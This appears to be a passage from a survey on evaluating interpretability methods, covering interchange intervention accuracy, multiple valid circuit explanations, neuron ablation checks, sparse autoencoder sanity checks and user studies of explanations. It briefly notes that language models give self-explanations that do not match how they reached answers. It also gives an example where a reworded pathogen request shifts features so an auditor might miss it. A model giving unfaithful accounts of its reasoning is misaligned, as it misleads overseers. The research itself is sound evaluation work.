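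IIA = (1/N) × Σ [1 if algorithm(b, V ← V(s)) = network(b, H ← H(s)), otherwise 0]

The sum runs over N pairs of inputs, and the arrow means "set to". An IIA of 1, or 100%, means the network's output matched the algorithm's after every swap.

Suppose V means "no arrears", and the algorithm approves an applicant who has a steady income and for whom V is true. Suppose also that we match V to w in Network Two, with w = 0 standing for no arrears. The algorithm and the network make the same decision for all four kinds of applicant. But if the source is (0, 0), an applicant with arrears and no steady income, the swap sets V to false and w to 0. The algorithm then refuses everyone, while the network approves anyone with a steady income. Their decisions therefore differ on two of the 16 possible pairs, and the IIA is 87.5%. If V instead means "a steady income but also arrears", and the algorithm refuses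 whenever V is true, the IIA is 100%. In the lender's records, where causal scrubbing missed the error, the algorithm with the false "no arrears" version of V still differs from the network on one pair in four.

*Inducing Causal Structure* gives a similar example of a network that is right on all four inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that when the base and source are the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. Including many such pairs therefore inflates the score.

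In a large model, a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, therefore matches each variable to a set of directions in the activations. Researchers can search for these directions by adjusting them to raise the IIA. This makes the test easier to pass, because the search may find directions that the model does not normally use but that give the right outputs when someone intervenes on them. Lin and Liu warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) that a high IIA does not rule this out.

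### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about mechanisms on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scale for causal claims. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. The paper illustrates this with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Typical evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
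|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a known change to the activations would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

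By this ranking, labels for internal features usually rest on association, because a label only describes the texts on which a feature is active. Activation patching, ablation and interchange interventions belong to the middle level. Joshi and colleagues put causal scrubbing and tests of necessity at the top level.

Counterfactuals can be the hardest claims to support, even though anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt with one activation changed. The rerun shows exactly what changing a single number in the network does. But to test a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher would need to know which activations amount to recognising harm and which others to hold fixed, and rerunning the model does not reveal either.

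Joshi and colleagues add that evidence of the right kind may still fit several explanations. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Interventions on a network can similarly fail to distinguish between explanations, sometimes a very large number of them.

### One network, tens of thousands of explanations

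Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one search, starting with circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted both the units' activations and the labels of the units feeding into them. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because it leaves out gates spread over several units.

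The other search began with algorithms. Of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that could fit in a network of this depth, Méloux and colleagues tested two, looking for groups of units that matched a formula's intermediate steps with perfect IIA. They found perfect mappings for both formulas, 159 in total, not counting any that a broader mapping included.

They then trained many more networks on various logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

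These criteria are strict, but there are several reasons why they leave so many answers:

- *Spare parts:* a network may calculate the same thing twice, and either calculation is then a perfect circuit. Larger networks have more room for this.
- *Ambiguous units:* a unit that adds up the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If activations of 1 and 2 count as "true", the unit is an OR gate. If only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. Both labels can be valid as long as the other units carry enough information to determine the output.
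- *Copies:* if a unit in one layer passes its value unchanged to a unit in the next, swapping either has the same effect. The test cannot tell which of them is the variable.
- *Different intermediate steps:* in Network Two, the algorithm that uses "no arrears" gets an IIA of only 87.5% when matched to w, but 100% when matched to the input B. The algorithm that uses "a steady income but also arrears" gets 100% when matched to w. Both are therefore perfect explanations of the same network.

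The last example also suggests that the counts exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, the two accounts of Network Two are incompatible, but a person could reasonably accept both, since one describes the overall rule and the other how the network applies it. Many of the 45,543 labellings probably differ only in the label of a unit or two. Even so, a researcher who finds one perfect circuit in these networks and calls it *the* mechanism is very likely to be wrong.

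It is less clear how far this applies to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do many more tasks, which may leave it less spare capacity. But the number of explanations rose with network size, and a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

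*Evaluating Explanations* cites two papers, from 2023 and 2024, that proposed mechanisms for the same model doing the same task. Both mechanisms seemed valid, but they were inconsistent with each other.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

In language models, researchers often ablate a group of neurons and compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, asked a 32-billion-parameter model a riddle about *The Lion King*. When the company removed 18 neurons that it had linked to the film, the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with these neurons removed and 0.91 with 18 random ones removed instead.

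*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used smaller models to investigate how much such results prove. The first experiment used ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that had a large effect on the answers when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to reworded questions, and the reduction was 24% on ten new questions.

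Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons carried anything about Paris or Stockholm. The model needed the neurons to have roughly their usual values, whichever capital the question asked about. Zero ablation alone would have made them look like a mechanism for recalling capitals.

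Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching in values from a chosen input. A researcher who wants to explain how a model knows the capital of France has to replace a neuron's value with its value on a similar question, because setting it to zero cannot show whether the neuron distinguishes one question from another.

In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while copying random neurons never did.

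A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer:

| Model | Cases where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, cases where separate subsets also did |
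|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. This makes sense, since a smaller push can reverse a narrow preference, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. Some of the effect was general disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer.

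These experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model and a single random comparison group in each. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons and does not claim to refute its result. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper that Yavuz discusses, also found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each small and faithful. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable. Méloux and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold in language models at least some of the time.

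### Networks that repair themselves, and pathways that lie idle

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, as with the name movers in GPT-2, because backup heads compensate when they are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found more generally that later layers can compensate for an ablated layer, which they called the Hydra effect. An ablation therefore measures how well the network performs without a part, which may be quite different from how much the part contributes when present.

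The opposite error is also possible. Unit w plays no part in distinguishing between the applicants in the lender's records, but setting it to 1 makes Network Two refuse everybody. The intervention has a real causal effect through a pathway that is inactive for all of these applicants.

When researchers patch a set of directions in a model's activations, the change in behaviour may come from a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues found such "dormant pathways" in language models. Lin and Liu report that activating a direction at right angles to the expected one could produce the same change in behaviour. A successful patch therefore shows one way to change the output, but it does not show that the model normally produces the output that way.

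### Internal features under paraphrase

If an explanation describes how a model handles a request, a small change in the request's wording should not change the explanation much. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for parts of models from five families.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active internal features before and after a paraphrase. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary, and a medium one replaced all the content words before the position under study. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrote the sentence. The table gives the overlap averaged across layers for two stand-ins for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B.

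| Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

An overlap of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means that only about 5 did. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a request about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them might have let the request through.

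Some of the change may come from the model itself. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the minor paraphrases, so a perfect explanation would have had to change too. Dictionary synonyms also do not always fit the context. Ladner and Althoff retrained one GPT-2 autoencoder to match the model on reworded inputs as well, which cut the upper bound they could prove on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive any rewording, which they attribute partly to GPT-2 itself.

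Yavuz's results were more stable. When a subset of the 12 neurons strongly affected a question, it usually had a strong effect on a rephrased version too, with rank correlations of about 0.98. Yavuz measured the effects of interventions, while Ladner and Althoff only looked at which features were active. The experiments also differed in the models they used and in how much they changed the wording. The features that matter for an answer may be more stable than the list of the most active ones, but neither experiment tests this directly.

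### Random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights check for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. It uses Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained as usual and others with random weights.

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well a language model can describe its features. One language model writes a description from texts that activate a feature, and researchers then test how well a language model can use that description to recognise other words that activate it. Heap and colleagues found that, in the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only when they replaced every word with fresh random noise.

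The descriptions could still be correct. A network with random weights still passes information about its input forward, so one of its features might respond only to the word "Tuesday". Such a feature is easy to describe but reveals nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks usually stayed tied to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to more varied ones. This suggests that a better measure is how far a feature goes beyond single words.

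Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. All of these came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard measures:

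| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it reports the effects of interventions. Partly random features do just as well on that test, so a good score doesn't establish that features are real parts of the model's mechanism. The results show that the measures are weak, but they don't show that trained autoencoders find nothing, because the other parts of these autoencoders were trained.

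Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features, so they could miss those behind rare but dangerous behaviour.

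### Whether MI repeats the failures of saliency maps

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to separate his work from saliency maps, and critics now say that mechanistic interpretability has repeated the failures of those maps. The parallels are close. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network, and some measures of autoencoders also barely change under randomisation. The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value, just as importance scores depend on the reference input. Different importance methods disagree about the same output, while different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well.

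Some researchers reply that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a model, and doesn't have to be the only true one. Defenders of the method that Makelov and colleagues had criticised made this argument as part of their response. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but always give the same predictions.

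The reply is partly convincing for a developer who wants a quick fix. It is less so when someone relies on the explanation in new circumstances, because two mechanisms that agree on all the tested inputs can differ on others. Networks One and Two, for example, give the same output for every ordinary applicant but different outputs for an applicant whom a clerk has entered as having two steady jobs. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a test task justifies wider conclusions only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

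Predicting a model's behaviour is also a demanding test of a claimed mechanism. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result doesn't cover circuits that researchers have tested by intervention, but it shows that an explanation of a model's internals doesn't automatically improve predictions.

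Some researchers argue that no single test is enough and that several should be combined. Barez and colleagues propose checking whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the explanation is stable, whether the parts it identifies are causally responsible, and whether people understand it. *Evaluating Explanations* adds virtues from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity, success on new data and being hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

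Combining tests would have caught several of the failures above. The neurons Yavuz linked to capital cities passed tests of causal effect and stability but failed a test of whether they carried the relevant information. Barez and colleagues acknowledge, though, that running all five of their tests may take too many resources for large studies. Extra criteria also cannot always select a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out in their networks, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra unit. They think a stricter form of causal abstraction may help, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving anything out.

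Researchers can improve these checks without new theory. They can replace activations with those from similar inputs instead of zeros, and compare trained networks and autoencoders with random ones. Yavuz also recommends reporting how many neurons are enough to produce the effect and how confident the model was before the intervention. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a standard control.

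The best defence of MI is probably that researchers can discover its errors by testing its claims. They found the backup heads by intervening on the same network, and interventions also exposed the dormant pathways and the capital-city neurons. Self-criticism is not unique to MI, since XAI researchers discovered the faults in saliency maps. But an importance score often does not imply any particular result of a new experiment, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from some popular methods can be no better than guessing at the effect of a small change. A claimed mechanism does predict such results. If w cancels the benefit of a steady income for people with arrears, zeroing w must lead to approval for someone with both, and anyone with the weights can check. This defence only helps if researchers make and test such predictions.

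### How often papers meet the causal standard

Lin and Liu argue that a paper making a causal claim should state the assumptions behind it, as economists are expected to do. For example, a claim based on activation patching assumes that the patch does not activate idle pathways. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers in mechanistic interpretability, including Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None tested whether its assumptions were false, although three ran sensitivity checks. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part.

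The audit has weaknesses. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. They also gave Wang and colleagues no credit for testing their claims, although Wang and colleagues had used their circuit to predict a mistake and then confirmed it. That experiment tested the proposed mechanism more than the assumptions behind the patching, but it could have proved the explanation wrong.

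Lin and Liu also had two people classify 30 papers, and again recorded no section on assumptions in any of them. Depending on how strictly they counted, 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions. But the two people read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which wouldn't show such a section, and they often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit, which included the main text, is therefore better evidence on this point.

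Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, using three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. They judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, or 47% if they excused common phrases such as "the circuit". Usually, the evidence came from an intervention, but the paper used a verb like "encodes" or "performs", which implies a counterfactual claim. About one claim in eight was two levels too high, such as a claim about what a model "represents" based only on a probe. Papers on finding circuits had the highest share of claims that could be read as too strong, at 64%.

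The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main classifications, and seven language models repeated them with moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues treated "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes", because a hurried reader might miss the caution. They warn that the figures measure how readers could misunderstand the papers, not how many of the findings are wrong. A reader can still use their method on any paper by ignoring the verbs and checking what the researchers changed, what they replaced it with, and which inputs they tried.

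## Testing an explanation with end users

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model without involving its readers. A user test measures whether the explanation helps people predict the model's outputs, notice its mistakes or make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. If a lender shows its loan officers the exact formulas for its neural network, the explanation is completely faithful, but a busy officer may still miss that someone left a digit out of the applicant's income. If it instead shows them a fluent paragraph unrelated to the network's calculation, officers may find it convincing and stop questioning the decision.

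### What researchers measure

Most user tests follow one of three designs:

- *Predicting the model:* participants see an input and guess what the model will output. Good guesses show that people understand how the model behaves, but not that the understanding helps them.
- *Deciding with the model's help:* some participants get the model's advice alone and others get the advice with an explanation. Researchers compare how often each group makes the right decision.
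- *Spotting errors:* researchers include cases where they know the model is wrong and see whether participants depart from its advice.

For yes-or-no decisions, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people judging listings with AI advice, names the four possible outcomes:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
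| Participant overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

Let p be the share of cases where the advice is right, a the share of right advice that people follow, and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose the lender's network is right about 80% of applicants, and officers follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 74%. If an explanation leads them to follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 80%, but only because they follow the network more often. Always following it would also give 80%.

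Researchers who report only accuracy can mistake an explanation that persuades users for one that helps them understand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists 13 studies that measured how often people accept wrong advice and 8 that measured how often they reject right advice. Other studies counted only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, which does not show whether they should have.

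### A model with nothing hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) used all three designs in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The only differences were whether the formula used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Because the weights are the model, showing them is as faithful as an explanation can be.

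In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who used an eight-input formula whose weights were hidden. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate, because on ordinary apartments the formula's estimates were better than their own.

The researchers also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so it priced them much too high. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people who had the formula's help made worse estimates than people who had no help, and those who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't.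 A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and typical American prices gave much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In another, participants estimated every price before they saw the formula. Those who then saw the weights corrected the formula's mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms.

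Participants received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for catching an error. Professional valuers might also be more careful. The experiments still show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output without getting better at using it.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it in each of the earlier experiments in which explanations were reported to improve decisions. For example, people were 51% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy.

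Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had scored as important. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, but could not get the largest ones by simply copying the AI.

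On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The pattern was the same for book reviews and logic questions.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, a small gain on those could cancel a large loss on the other 8. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, and its mistakes were usually easy for people to see.

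The logic questions show most clearly that an explanation can persuade people without being faithful. No automatic method could produce good explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. These arguments did not describe the AI's calculation at all, yet they still led people to accept its wrong answers. LIME's highlights may mislead people even when they are accurate, because when the AI wrongly calls a review positive, they mark the positive words that caused the error.

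Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They liked the version in which one of the researchers, rather than LIME, chose the phrases to highlight. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would have recommended an explanation that made no clear difference to people's decisions.

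Explanations can help experts more. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which domain experts did realistic tasks with either an AI's advice alone or the advice plus heatmaps showing what had influenced it. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the experts' median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the advice alone. An expert can look at the area a heatmap highlights and check whether anything is wrong there, but someone reading a highlighted phrase in a beer review has no such independent check.

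### Data scientists misreading the charts

People who build models might use explanations better than laypeople. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this at a large technology company. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, and planted faults in its data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model then predicted a spike in income at age 38.

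Five participants used SHAP charts, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can read the model directly. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six kinds of problem that Kaur and colleagues looked for. Only 4 of the 11 questioned the spike at 38. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

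In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues scrambled the explanations for about half of the participants, rearranging the names of the input features so that the least important appeared most important, and the reverse. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were as confident in the explanations and as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the real charts. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment, and few mentioned any suspicion about the data or the tools. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

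Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less tiring. The tools explained different models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the charts. Both groups had a written tutorial, but few participants in either could say what the charts showed. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular. Even if an engineer runs the checks in the earlier sections and finds the scores stable and faithful, colleagues may still misread them.

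### Pooling the experiments

Experiments vary widely in their tasks and participants, so researchers have combined their results statistically. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an early analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, in which people performed better with explainable AI support, particularly on text tasks. Part of such a gain could come from the AI's advice, so the gain alone does not show that the explanations helped.

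Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers shift their attention to other questions, such as how to divide the work.

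The results behind this average vary widely. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and together the two reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were worse than the AI (55% against 73%), and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This fits the success of heatmaps with experts, so an average near zero does not rule out a large benefit for some users.

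The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Its October run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI help beat people alone by 0.53, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone.

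That does not overturn the earlier result. The analysis compares different experiments, so the ones with explanations may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. We would also expect larger gains over unaided people if explanations simply made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were. To tell whether explanations improve people's judgement or only persuade them, researchers would have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

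### How many papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

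The figure is a lower bound, and the true share is probably much higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" and "interview", but not next to "study". The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper mentions "user studies" and none of the phrases on the list, so the search would have missed an experiment with 1,626 participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted machine learning conference papers and put the share at 11%. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations with users.

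Even one in five is low for a field usually defined as making models understandable to people. Experiments on the model can support a claim that an explanation is faithful, but a claim that it is understandable has to be tested on people. Of the 237 relevant papers that used the language of human evaluation, 109 did no such testing. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some research doesn't need it, including work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries that experts can check directly.

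The existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some tested only two or three experts, and many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Some just asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Given what Kaur et al. and Bansal et al. found, people's opinion of an explanation is poor evidence that it helps them.

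### Showing users the inside of a chatbot

MI researchers usually write for each other, but some expect their methods to reach the public. Sharkey and colleagues suggest a dashboard that shows which internal features are influencing a chatbot's answers as it writes them, and warns the user when a dangerous one becomes active. They think this would help people judge how far to trust the chatbot. A user could instead ask the chatbot to explain itself, but language models often give convincing reasons that do not match how they arrived at an answer.

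*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. The training data were conversations in which language models played different kinds of people. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations of the same type.

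They then intervened with a second set of probes, which worked better for this purpose. By moving activations along a probe's direction, they could make the chatbot answer as if the user belonged to a different group. GPT-4 compared the answers and identified the intended group in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the characteristic. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. The experiment meets Barez and colleagues' standard for mechanistic work because it involved both examining and changing activations, but it does not explain how the model calculates the user's status.

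Nineteen people used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They used it first without the dashboard, then with the display, and then with controls for correcting it. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). Participants said they were more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard, and rated their wish to see the display at 6.1 out of 7.

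Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set the status to low, and got eight days. A woman got better answers when she told the chatbot she was a man. Users without training could therefore discover something about the model that its answers alone would not have revealed. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the inferences, and seven worried about privacy.

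Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly, which is a doubtful basis for trust. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The dashboard was a faithful explanation because it accurately reported the chatbot's mistake. Conversely, a chatbot that correctly infers someone's age may still give them bad travel advice. Chen and colleagues measured the display's accuracy and people's attitudes, but not whether people made better decisions or caught more errors. Most participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology.

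### Letting non-experts run the experiments

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tries to give laypeople the tools of MI through a web page where they can run activation patching by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. Each cell uses the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer and shows which words that layer's activations are closest to. A user can copy an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum and see the answer change from Rome to Paris.

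Before building it, they held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour in prompts they had written themselves. One student wrote a list of pairs ending with "pilot:" to see whether the model would show a gender stereotype. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". The students found it much easier to try a technique on one prompt than to design an experiment that would support a general claim.

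Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how transformers work, in a study with 61 non-experts. The test of what people learned was inconclusive, so it shows neither that one tool was better nor that they were equally good. People using PatchLens reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 people using the guide. Non-experts can therefore run interventions on a large model, but it is still unclear whether doing so teaches them anything they can use.

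Most neighbouring work also measures something other than the quality of decisions, or tests people who are already experts:

- Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, had an AI model write plain descriptions of circuit diagrams and other analyses. Users clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones.
- *ConceptViz* (2025) helps people explore internal features, but its 12 test users were computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders.
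- *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers sliders that change a model's activations to adjust the style of a text. Its experiment with 16 people compared the sliders with ordinary prompting on effort, sense of control and preference.

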